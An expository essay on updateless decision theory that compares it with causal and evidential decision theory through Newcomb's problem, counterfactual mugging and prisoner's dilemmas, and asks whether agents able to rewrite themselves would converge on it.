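# Updateless decision theory as a convergent endpoint: reflective stability and Pareto optimality in conflicts

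## What is updateless decision theory, and what would it mean to converge on it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that it should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Two positions dominate the philosophical literature. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, given what it now knows. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it.

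Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a newer rival to CDT and EDT. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a function from possible observations to actions. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under a fixed prior, the probabilities it assigned before making any of those observations. It then follows that policy whatever it observes, even when it can see that the act will cost it money. CDT and EDT are updateful, meaning that their agents evaluate individual acts by their current beliefs, after updating on what they have observed.

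Some defenders of UDT suspect that all reasoning agents would eventually adopt it, either because it alone is stable under self-examination or because only updateless agents avoid wasteful conflicts. These are different claims, and neither is obviously true. Before assessing them, it helps to compare the three theories on the same problems.

### Three problems

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled box B and left. She put the million in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

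An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the choice is worth $990,000 on average. If it takes both boxes, box B is only 1% likely to be full, and the average is $11,000. It therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can no longer affect the contents of box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So it takes both, and since the predictor can follow the same argument, it usually gets $1,000. A UDT agent takes one box, as EDT recommends, because the prediction tracks its policy and it has seen nothing yet that could separate its current beliefs from its prior.

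The only change in Gary Drescher's 2006 variant is that both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes. A CDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both, for the same reason as before. So does an EDT agent, because given that box B is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only B brings $1,000,000. A UDT agent compares the average payoffs of policies, as calculated before it sees the boxes. If its policy is to leave box A when both boxes are full and take both when B is empty, it finds B full 99% of the time and gets $1,000,000, and finds B empty 1% of the time and gets $1,000, for an average of $990,010. A policy of always taking both boxes averages $11,000. So the UDT agent leaves the $1,000 in box A, even though it can see the million in box B and knows that the predictor can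 no longer take it back.

Many people find this perverse. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it in the desert. Many people's intuition here is that paying is rational, yet the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes: someone gives the agent a large benefit if and only if she predicts that it will afterwards give up a small sum. It is hard to keep both intuitions, though either could be the mistaken one.

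The problem that most sharply separates UDT from its rivals is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in these puzzles who predicts reliably and never lies, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Nesov stipulates that the agent had no warning, and so no chance to commit in advance, and that the deal will never be repeated. CDT and EDT agents keep their $100, since paying now brings them nothing. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

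| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes box B only | takes box B only |
| Transparent boxes, both full | takes both boxes | takes both boxes | takes box B only |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | keeps the $100 | keeps the $100 | pays the $100 |

The bottom row of the table assumes that the agents give no weight to the possibility that they are being simulated. Omega may make its prediction by simulating the agent, so an agent that hears the request might wonder whether it is the simulation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum where Nesov posted, notes that CDT and EDT agents who give that possibility some weight can end up paying too.

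### The updateless rule

Write π for a policy, w for a world that the agent's prior allows, P(w) for the prior probability of that world, and U(w, π) for the utility the agent ends up with in w if π is its policy. A UDT agent follows the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

In counterfactual mugging there are two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability ½. An updateful agent that has seen tails sets the probability of heads to zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts in its expected utility calculation, while a UDT agent still counts it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right in one world, which has probability 0.99, and wrong in the other, which has probability 0.01.

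The rule goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted his problem on 19 March that year and Dai followed on 13 August, without yet using the name "updateless". Eliezer Yudkowsky had been talking about an unpublished "timeless decision theory", and Dai, tired of waiting for it, put together an alternative from ideas circulating on the forum. He pictured the agent as a program, and the universe as a larger program that runs the agent's program inside it. When the agent chooses an output for a given input, it therefore settles what every copy of its program returns on that input, as well as what any logically equivalent program returns, such as an accurate simulation inside a predictor.

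Dai's agent never explicitly updates its probabilities, but it still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different answers after different observations. In one of his examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states a probability that it will be red, and it scores better the more probability it put on the colour that appears. The best policy is to say one half for the first ball and, if that ball was red, four ninths for the next, just as an agent that updated would. Not updating changes an agent's choice only when what it would do after one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else. CDT and UDT agents also disagree in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to update on, but there they disagree about whether the prediction varies with the choice.

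Choosing whole policies was a later fix to UDT. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes both of Dai's versions. In the original, UDT1, the agent chooses only the best output for the input it has received, judged by its prior. In UDT1.1, it chooses the best policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and then looks up its own case. The LessWrong entry gives an example where the two differ. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. A UDT1 agent that expects it would say "$10" on seeing the other face will say "$10" as well. A UDT1.1 agent chooses both answers together and always gets $20. From here on, "UDT" without a number means UDT1.1.

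Whether a UDT agent pays a counterfactual mugger depends on its prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second character, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. A UDT agent therefore pays counterfactual muggers only if its prior makes them common enough relative to those who reward refusal.

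Functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is UDT's closest relative. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Both will show 7336, though neither causes the other to. A good predictor's model of an agent matches the agent for the same reason. This kind of dependence, where two choices come from the same or similar reasoning, is called logical correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish it from statistical association. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, smoking would be evidence of cancer, but the lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, so an FDT agent who likes smoking would smoke.

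In the paper's equations, an FDT agent picks an act in response to an observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent picks a policy, and that this matters in some dilemmas with several agents. Under that version, their remaining disagreement with Dai is over how to work out what follows from a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares alter a node in a graph of dependencies, much as CDT theorists do. According to a remark by Soares in the LessWrong entry, Dai would rather condition on the choice, as EDT does.

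Neither side has a finished method, and the gap lies in the term U(w, π) in the formula above. To evaluate that term, the agent has to know what would be true if its own algorithm, which has one definite output, had a different one. This is a logical counterfactual, which starts from a mathematical falsehood. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein say they know of no formal method for evaluating such counterfactuals that would serve a decision theory. The gap does no harm in the three problems above, because each one stipulates how the predictor's behaviour varies with the agent's policy. If a second decision-maker replaces the predictor, there may be no such stipulation.

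### A conflict between two agents

The standard model of a conflict is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect, once, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's utility given first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs and know it. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other player cooperating and holds p fixed while comparing its own moves. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. A UDT agent reasons that both players will do whatever its algorithm returns. Each gets 2 if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so the agent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agents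 don't cooperate out of kindness, since each cares only about its own payoff and sees that the two payoffs must match.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player exploits the other, because moving from (3, 0) to any other cell leaves the exploiter worse off. Pareto optimality therefore rules out only waste. A Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair, and when there are several, the criterion doesn't determine which one the players should settle on. Because Pareto optimality is a property of outcomes, a decision theory can lead to Pareto-optimal results only in a particular game against a particular opponent, so anyone making a claim about "conflicts" in general has to specify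 which games and opponents they mean.

### Three claims under one word

People who call UDT convergent may mean any of three things. The first is that UDT is reflectively stable, which means that a UDT agent that could rewrite itself would not choose to use a different theory. The second is that agents who start out with other theories would turn themselves into UDT agents if they could. The third is that two UDT agents in a conflict reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Any of these claims can hold without the others.

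A decision theory can endorse itself without other agents converting to it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a hopeless theory that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent with this rule, offered the options "keep my rule" and "replace my rule", keeps its rule. The rule is perfectly stable under that wording, but nobody expects other agents to adopt it. Even if UDT were the only stable theory, conversion would require the further premise that agents who keep rewriting themselves eventually stop. They might instead cycle among unstable theories. Agents can also convert to a theory that does not endorse itself. Suppose a patron pays every CDT agent to install UDT, then pays every UDT agent more to remove it. The CDT agents would all install UDT and then remove it for the larger payment.

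Pareto optimality is also independent of self-endorsement. Two agents may each be convinced that its own reasoning has no bearing on the other's move and that the other cannot inspect its code. By the arithmetic above, each then expects one unit more from defecting than from cooperating, so neither has a reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator. Both are content with how they decide, but they get 1 each when mutual cooperation would give them 2 each. Two agents built to cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma do get 2 each, which is Pareto optimal, but the pair is unstable because either agent, if it cares only about its own payoff and can change its rule unobserved, would get 3 by becoming a defector.

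The Pareto improvement from 1 to 2 requires both players to adopt UDT. An agent that adopts it alone, against an opponent who defects regardless, still gets 1. Even if both adopt it, they do so for their own reasons, at different times and with different priors, so there is no guarantee that either one's choice tracks the other's.

An exchange in a LessWrong comment thread shows how easily these claims are conflated. One participant suggested that agents might converge on UDT, perhaps because no other theory is reflectively stable, or perhaps because only UDT agents reach Pareto-optimal outcomes in conflicts. He asked what that would imply about how people reasoned before anyone had thought of UDT. The other participant doubted both reasons. He did not think UDT was necessarily stable, or the only stable theory. He also pointed out that a UDT agent will defect against a CDT agent in a prisoner's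 dilemma, because the CDT agent defects regardless, so they reach an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. The payoffs above support this, since against an agent that is certain to defect, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1.

The proponent conceded that he knew of no clear argument for either property, and said he had meant only that two UDT agents would pick a Pareto-optimal policy where two CDT agents might not. He argued instead that a CDT agent able to foresee the effects of every complete policy would replace itself with a machine that carries out the best one. The sceptic accepted that agents would tend to move towards UDT, but said that a CDT agent's replacement would differ from UDT over any prediction made before the rewriting, and that even two UDT agents can defect on each other in some cases. The proponent replied that those agents defect because they are not updateless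 enough, since they take account of logical facts they have worked out. This may be right, but it changes the theory under discussion. An agent that ignores some of its own mathematical conclusions is stranger than one that pays Omega, and the formula above does not specify which conclusions it should ignore.

Dai was cautious about games from the start. In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he described two people who each design a program to face some single-player tests, such as Newcomb's problem, and then a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against the other's program, with their code hidden. He did not think it irrational for the human designers to defect in such a game. But if so, they should build their programs to defect too, even if that means writing an exception into an updateless algorithm. He said he did not know the right solution. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision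 Theory?* (2010), by the forum writer AlephNeil, states more bluntly that UDT is for problems with a single player, and that any others count as "robots" whose behaviour the agent tries to work out from their code.

Threats show what goes wrong beyond that boundary. In an example from the LessWrong entry, Alice says that she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, a CDT Alice lets it go, because beating him up would only leave her worse off. A UDT Alice carries out the threat if, under her prior, Bob rarely steals from people who carry out such threats, since she then rarely has to do it. In an early comment, Dai analyzed a game with the same structure and noticed that the would-be cheat can also choose a policy in this way. Bob can adopt the policy of stealing no matter what he predicts, expecting Alice to foresee it and see no point in punishing him. Dai thought that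 UDT dealt with every conflict between an agent's earlier and later preferences as long as only one agent was involved. He called the behavior of UDT agents in games with several players an open problem, and he said that what was missing was a theory of logical uncertainty that an agent could use to work out how its own computation correlates with everybody else's.

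## Does an updateless agent endorse its own decision theory?

Dai's confidence about problems with a single agent rests on a short argument, which starts from a problem for CDT and EDT agents. If they hear about counterfactual mugging before Omega has predicted anything, they want to pay on tails, but once the coin has landed tails they would rather keep the $100. These agents lack what philosophers call dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines this roughly as the condition that it is rational to settle on a plan in advance, sure of following it, if and only if it is rational to take each step of the plan when the time comes. An agent whose theory violates this condition has a motive to commit itself in advance, or to rewrite itself as a program that pays.

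### Why a UDT agent keeps to its policy

A UDT agent has no such motive. Before it observes anything, it ranks all its policies by expected utility under its prior and picks the best one, π*. After it sees the coin land tails, it ranks the policies again using the same prior and utility function, so π* is still at the top. It knows that paying will cost it $100, but the ranking already included that loss.

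If the agent is offered a pill that would turn it into a CDT agent, taking the pill is one more act that a policy can prescribe. Taking it on tails amounts to refusing to pay Omega, and a policy of refusing ranks below a policy of paying, so the agent declines the pill. The same reasoning applies to any other change to the agent's program. Some policy on the original list already does whatever the new program would do, and π* is at least as good as that policy.

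Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned this argument into a theorem, the first of its kind for UDT as far as they knew. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. For every act of self-modification, they imagine a look-alike act that leaves the agent's code alone, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. They then take a policy that includes self-modification, replace each such act with its look-alike, and write in the responses that the modification would have forced. The result is the effective policy, eff(π), which looks the same from outside. Their fairness assumption is that only effective policies matter:

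if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then EU(π₁) = EU(π₂).

A self-modifying policy and its effective version have the same effective policy, so they are equally good. Self-modification can therefore never beat the best policy that doesn't self-modify. The theorem covers only modifications that are certain to work and that fix particular responses.

The theorem also allows ties. A UDT agent could replace itself with a lookup table that lists the responses in π*, and by its own standards it would lose nothing. So the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour is stable, but its code might change completely. If running the full decision procedure used expensive electricity, the agent would even prefer the table. That would not contradict the theorem, because its fairness assumption rules out cases where two policies with the same outward behaviour differ in value.

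### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the agent keeps its prior fixed. If it adopted its current beliefs as a new prior after seeing tails, it would refuse to pay, like any updateful agent. Which prior it should keep is a separate question. With a fixed prior, its policy can still respond to evidence, as in Dai's urn example.

Demski and colleagues work out when an updateless agent should use evidence in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the coin then lands on the losing side, Omega asks for $10. If it lands on the winning side, Omega may pay $100, depending on what it predicts. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay unless the losing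 side has a probability above 10/11. If Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the tosses show. This is because willingness to pay after one run of tosses raises the payout in worlds where the agent saw a different run. In both versions, the agent uses the evidence exactly where Omega's prediction does, so it gains nothing by replacing its prior with a better-informed one.

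The utility function also has to stay fixed. An agent that wants to save for old age, but will turn into a gambler at forty, ranks its policies differently at thirty-nine and forty-one. At thirty-nine it would rewrite itself to prevent the change if it could, and keeping the same prior does not remove this incentive.

The agent must also be able to find the best policy. An agent that chooses between two acts after receiving ten yes-or-no signals has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a 309-digit number. If it adopts the best policy it has found so far, further thought may reveal a better one and give it a reason to change its choice. Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles everything, so no earlier stage of the agent has to trust a later one. They would prefer a result that respects the principle that an agent should be able to trust its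 later self without predicting exactly what it will do, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle.

An updateless agent may also reject its own decision theory when a problem is unfair, meaning that it penalizes the agent for its algorithm regardless of what the agent has done or would do. Suppose an inspector reads every agent's source code on Friday and imposes a $1,000 fine on any agent that ranks policies by a fixed prior. A UDT agent that learns of this on Thursday can either keep its code and pay the fine, or avoid it by rewriting itself as a lookup table that gives the same answers in every later situation. Rewriting leaves it $1,000 better off, so by UDT's own standard, the agent should stop using UDT.

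The inspector could fine CDT agents just as easily. Demski and colleagues conclude that any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish an agent for keeping its theory. In their examples, punishing an agent for walking east is fair, because it can walk another way, but punishing it for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair.

The line between fair and unfair problems is less neutral than those examples suggest. The fairness assumption lets payoffs depend on the agent's whole effective policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so Omega counts as fair. A defender of CDT could answer that Omega also punishes people for the kind of agent they are. When the coin lands heads, they have not done anything yet, and Omega withholds $10,000 because of what they would have done on tails. If a stricter notion of fairness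 let payoffs depend only on actual acts and their effects, counterfactual mugging would be excluded from the comparison, and UDT would lose its clearest advantage.

### From single acts to whole policies

UDT1, Dai's original algorithm, comes closer to satisfying the Vingean Principle because it chooses each act while still uncertain about its other acts. But a UDT1 agent does not always endorse its own theory, as Demski and colleagues show with a two-button game. Someone offers the agent a red button and a green one, lets it press one, and erases its memory of the press. They then tell the agent that this is the second round and offer the buttons again. The agent knows throughout that it will get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each.

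Let q be the prior probability that the agent presses green in the other round. Pressing green now is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so a UDT1 agent presses red if q is below one third. If its prior is that low in both rounds, it presses red twice, which confirms its low expectation of pressing green, and it gets $5. Such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself as a program that always presses green. The problem arises only because the agent knows which round it is in. If the two rounds looked identical, it would have to press the same button in both, and it would choose green.

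Dai had assumed that picking the best act for each observation would produce the best policy, because an agent's choices in different situations are logically correlated. He gave a counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, a LessWrong post from February 2010. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must output A or B. Each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. The copies have the same code and goals, but knowing that they reason the same way doesn't tell either of them which one should output A.

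Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does. Two of the four policies in this game are worth $20 in total. One outputs A on input 1 and B on input 2, and the other does the reverse. Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, makes both copies choose the same policy, so their outputs differ. In the button game, an agent following the same procedure compares green twice with red twice and chooses green.

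Not everyone was sure that UDT1 needed the repair. UDT1 relies on what McAllister calls a mathematical intuition, a function that gives the probability of each course of events if the algorithm returns a certain output. The definition of UDT1 does not specify this function. In the forum discussion, one commenter wrote down a function under which the copy with input 1 says A and the copy with input 2 says B. Nesov called this cheating, because the commenter had built the right answer into the agent's beliefs. UDT1 would need a general method of forming such beliefs that leads to the right answer on its own, and the commenter had not supplied one.

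Demski and colleagues prove a self-endorsement theorem for UDT1, but only by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts, considered alone, also looks at least as good as what the agent would do. The agent that presses red twice violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but a single press of green looks worse. They acknowledge that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption.

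The paper therefore adds another theorem, in which the agent knows only that its later acts will follow the UDT1 rule. This theorem still assumes away coordination problems, and it allows each self-modification to change only one response. The agent must also expect its later choice to be as good as if it had already worked out what to choose. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof for this more realistic agent therefore has to assume that it coordinates with itself, while the easier proof is for an agent that could never finish its calculations.

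### The guard and the inmate

FDT, as the equations in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper state it, has the same flaw as UDT1. A forum post, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, shows this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Someone copies a deterministic agent and sets the copies against each other. A random draw makes one the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns its own role but cannot communicate with its twin. The inmate's payoff comes first:

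| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets one unit more than an inmate would in the same position, but both have the same incentives. Defecting gives a player 2 more units if the other cooperates and 4 more if the other defects.

An FDT agent that finds itself the guard considers what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate" or "defect" for the input "guard". The inmate's move is the same function's output for a different input, and the two outputs need not match. The guard therefore treats the inmate's move as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with −1 and 0.

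An agent that chooses a policy before the draw knows that its twin will have the same policy, and that it is equally likely to get either role:

| Policy of both twins | Payoff as inmate | Payoff as guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

A UDT agent cooperates in both roles. An FDT agent that decides act by act and anticipates the game would want to modify itself to do the same.

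One objection discussed in the post is that both decisions may stem from a common computation, which would link them. That may be true, but the method in Yudkowsky and Soares's equations can't use the link, because it sets the value of one node in the dependency graph and cuts every arrow leading into that node. Changing the guard's decision in this way changes neither the common computation nor the inmate's decision.

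A commenter called Menotim gave a better reply, pointing to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which chooses a policy. In that version, the agent intervenes on a policy node upstream of both decisions in the graph, so it cooperates in both roles, like a UDT agent. The post's author accepted this and added a correction at the top. The dilemma is therefore an argument against choosing acts one at a time, and it doesn't favour UDT over FDT once both theories choose policies.

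### Values that refer to "me"

The averages in the last table weight the guard's and the inmate's payoffs equally. An agent that has just learned that it is the guard might object that it doesn't care what happens to inmates. It would be expressing an indexical value, which is a value that refers to the agent's own position. Such an agent cares about what happens to itself, rather than to whoever occupies a certain room.

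Indexical values are unstable under reflection even without a predictor. Suppose that a machine will copy a selfish agent tonight and put one copy in room A and the other in room B. In the morning, the copy in room A can press a button that gives it $10 and takes $100 from the copy in room B. Tonight the agent thinks it equally likely that it will wake up in either room, so it values a press at (10 − 100)/2 = −$45 and prefers that the button not be pressed. In the morning, the copy in room A knows where it is, cares only about itself, and presses. The agent can foresee this tonight, which gives it a reason to change its values before it is copied so that each copy will care about both.

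The form of UDT's utility function excludes indexical values. In McAllister's formal statement, the function assigns a number to each complete history of the programs that make up the world. Such a history records that the copy in room A gained $10 and that the copy in room B lost $100, but not which of them is "me". A UDT agent can still favour the occupant of room A, but its copy in room B has the same utility function and will do so too, so the two copies never disagree about which history is better.

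Dai has doubted whether this solves the problem or merely assumes it away. He put "solves" in quotation marks because UDT avoids the conflict by supposing that agents have no indexical values, and humans seem to have them. For example, someone may dread her own pain more than a duplicate's. UDT cannot express that difference, so it gives her no guidance.

One reply was that non-indexical values are unstable too if the agent is updateful. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money a famine relief fund has, and Omega offers the fund the bargain in counterfactual mugging. The agent's values don't refer to itself, but if it updates, it will plan to pay and then refuse once the coin lands tails. So indexical values are not the only source of instability, and an agent without them still needs UDT's fixed prior. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Dai, because it gives a selfish agent no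 reason to stop being selfish.

Another participant in the discussion went further, arguing that committing in advance to care about one's copies always makes sense, so an agent that fails to do so is irrational in much the same way as someone who abandons his long-term plans out of impatience. A third suggestion was that every copy should serve the original's interests. That value would be stable, but it's doubtful whether it would still be indexical, since all the copies would aim to benefit one fixed person.

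The argument for caring about one's copies also depends on when the agent hears it. Before the copying, the agent gains by making both copies care about each other. Afterward, the copy in room A has no reason to start caring about the copy in room B, because doing so would cost it $10 and bring it nothing it now wants. It might well change its values to prepare for future copying, but it would still press the button.

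## What do causal and evidential agents become if they can rewrite themselves?

A UDT agent with a fixed prior and fixed values has no reason to change how it behaves, but CDT and EDT agents often do. If CDT and EDT agents would turn themselves into UDT agents, the choice between theories would matter only until the first rewrite. A theory's successor is the decision procedure that an agent using the theory would install in itself. Forum writers call the successor of CDT "Son of CDT".

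### The argument for convergence

Suppose a CDT agent can replace its program with any other at seven in the morning. It knows that a predictor will read its program at nine, decide whether to fill the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and offer it both boxes at noon. A CDT agent would take both boxes at noon. But its choice of program at seven causally affects what the predictor reads, and therefore whether she fills the opaque box. If she is right 99% of the time, switching to a program that takes only the opaque box raises the agent's average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. So the agent rewrites itself, and it would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

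*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a similar example with the prisoner's dilemma. Someone is about to copy a CDT agent and make it play against its copy. If the agent keeps CDT, both will defect and get 1 each. If it turns itself into a cooperator first, the copy will cooperate too, and they will get 2 each. An agent using CDT would therefore choose to give it up before being copied.

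An agent can't prepare for every such problem separately, because it doesn't know which ones it will meet. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a more general step, in which the agent commits to act in every later problem as it would have committed to act if it had known about that problem when it rewrote itself. An agent that could compute the causal results of every complete policy could do this by replacing itself with a program that follows the best one.

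This is the strongest argument for convergence, because a causal decision theorist would accept everything it assumes about what makes an act good. The agent rewrites itself because it wants good effects, and the program with the best effects pays counterfactual muggers and leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, provided that the predictions come after the rewrite. The agent never has to conclude that it ought to ignore its observations. An EDT agent already takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it has the same motive to prepare for counterfactual mugging.

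The argument assumes an ideal agent that can rank all its policies and rewrite itself at will. One forum commenter doubted that real agents would become completely updateless, since they are closer to bundles of heuristics that selection happened to favour. People have limited forms of updatelessness, such as a disposition to retaliate even when doing so no longer benefits them.

### What the successor of CDT ignores

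The policy with the best causal results from seven o'clock onward sometimes differs from the one UDT recommends. Suppose a different predictor read the agent's program at six and filled her box then. The agent can't change the contents of that box at seven, so according to CDT, a program that takes only box B would forgo $1,000. The agent therefore installs a program that takes one box if the prediction depends causally on the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise.

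A CDT agent has a motive to write this exception as long as it thinks it might meet a problem it covers, though some forum participants have doubted this. One saw no motive, since at seven the agent is choosing a program rather than boxes. Another argued that a successor that always takes one box would end up richer, so a CDT agent that wants money should prefer it. But a CDT agent judges programs by their causal effects, and no program it installs at seven can affect what the predictor did at six. If the agent is certain that it won't meet such a problem, it is indifferent and could install either program.

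The successor's choice depends on causation, and times of day are only a rough guide to that. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if Omega examined the successor, but takes both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out what it would write. So if a predictor copies the original program at six, but doesn't study the copy or fill the box until nine, the successor still takes both boxes.

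Soares and Fallenstein explain the difference using an agent's "optimization target", which combines its preferences with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. CDT's target drifts because the agent considers, at each moment, only what it can cause from then on. In their example with the copies, an agent that misses its chance to rewrite itself before the copying may get another chance afterwards. By then, CDT recommends staying a defector, because neither copy can cause the other to change. This reverses CDT's earlier advice, even though the agent's preferences are the same. A successor theory stops the drift by fixing the target at the time of the rewrite, so anything the agent already couldn't affect at that time remains outside its influence.

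This can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. She can release a virus that will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million, but she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself after she obtains the code and before she decides. If the AI would use this chance to make itself refuse to pay, she could work that out from the code and would not release the virus.

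A CDT agent doesn't use the chance to make itself refuse. It reasons that the blackmailer's prediction depends on her copy of its code, which it can't affect, and that refusing will cost it another $50 million if the virus comes anyway. If it is sure she will predict payment, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being turned into a refuser. Rewriting itself earlier would not have helped if she was working from the original code. Any successor a CDT agent would write also pays the blackmailer.

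### Four cases

The successors of CDT and EDT differ from each other and from UDT. In the table below, the CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves at seven o'clock, and each predictor reads the program the agent has when she makes her prediction. The boxes are opaque. The UDT agent keeps its program, and its prior dates from before all the predictions and coin tosses.

| Problem | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT | UDT agent with an early prior |
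|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, prediction before the rewrite | takes both boxes | takes box B only | takes box B only |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction after the rewrite | takes box B only | takes box B only | takes box B only |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails seen before the rewrite | keeps the $100 | keeps the $100 | pays the $100 |
| Counterfactual mugging, toss and prediction after the rewrite | pays the $100 | pays the $100 | pays the $100 |

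When the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction before the agent rewrites itself, a CDT agent's successor takes both boxes, because the rewrite can't affect a prediction already made. The predictor can foresee this, so the successor usually gets only $1,000. An EDT agent treats its choice of program as evidence about what the predictor foresaw. It prefers a program that takes one box, because if it installs one, the predictor probably foresaw that and filled the box. This works only if the agent hasn't yet learned what is in the box. A UDT agent takes one box because the prediction depends on its policy.

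When the prediction comes after the rewrite, all three agents take one box. The CDT agent chose its program knowing that the program would cause the prediction, and the EDT agent chose its program knowing that the choice was evidence of the prediction. The UDT agent keeps its original program, which already takes one box.

If the agents have already seen the coin land tails by seven o'clock, the CDT and EDT agents expect to lose $100 and gain nothing by adopting a program that pays Omega, so their successors keep the money. The UDT agent still counts what it could have won on heads, so it pays.

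If neither the toss nor the prediction has happened by seven, the CDT and EDT agents count that win too. The CDT agent counts it because installing a successor that pays causes Omega to predict payment, and the EDT agent counts it because installing one is evidence that Omega will predict payment. Both successors therefore pay, as the UDT agent does.

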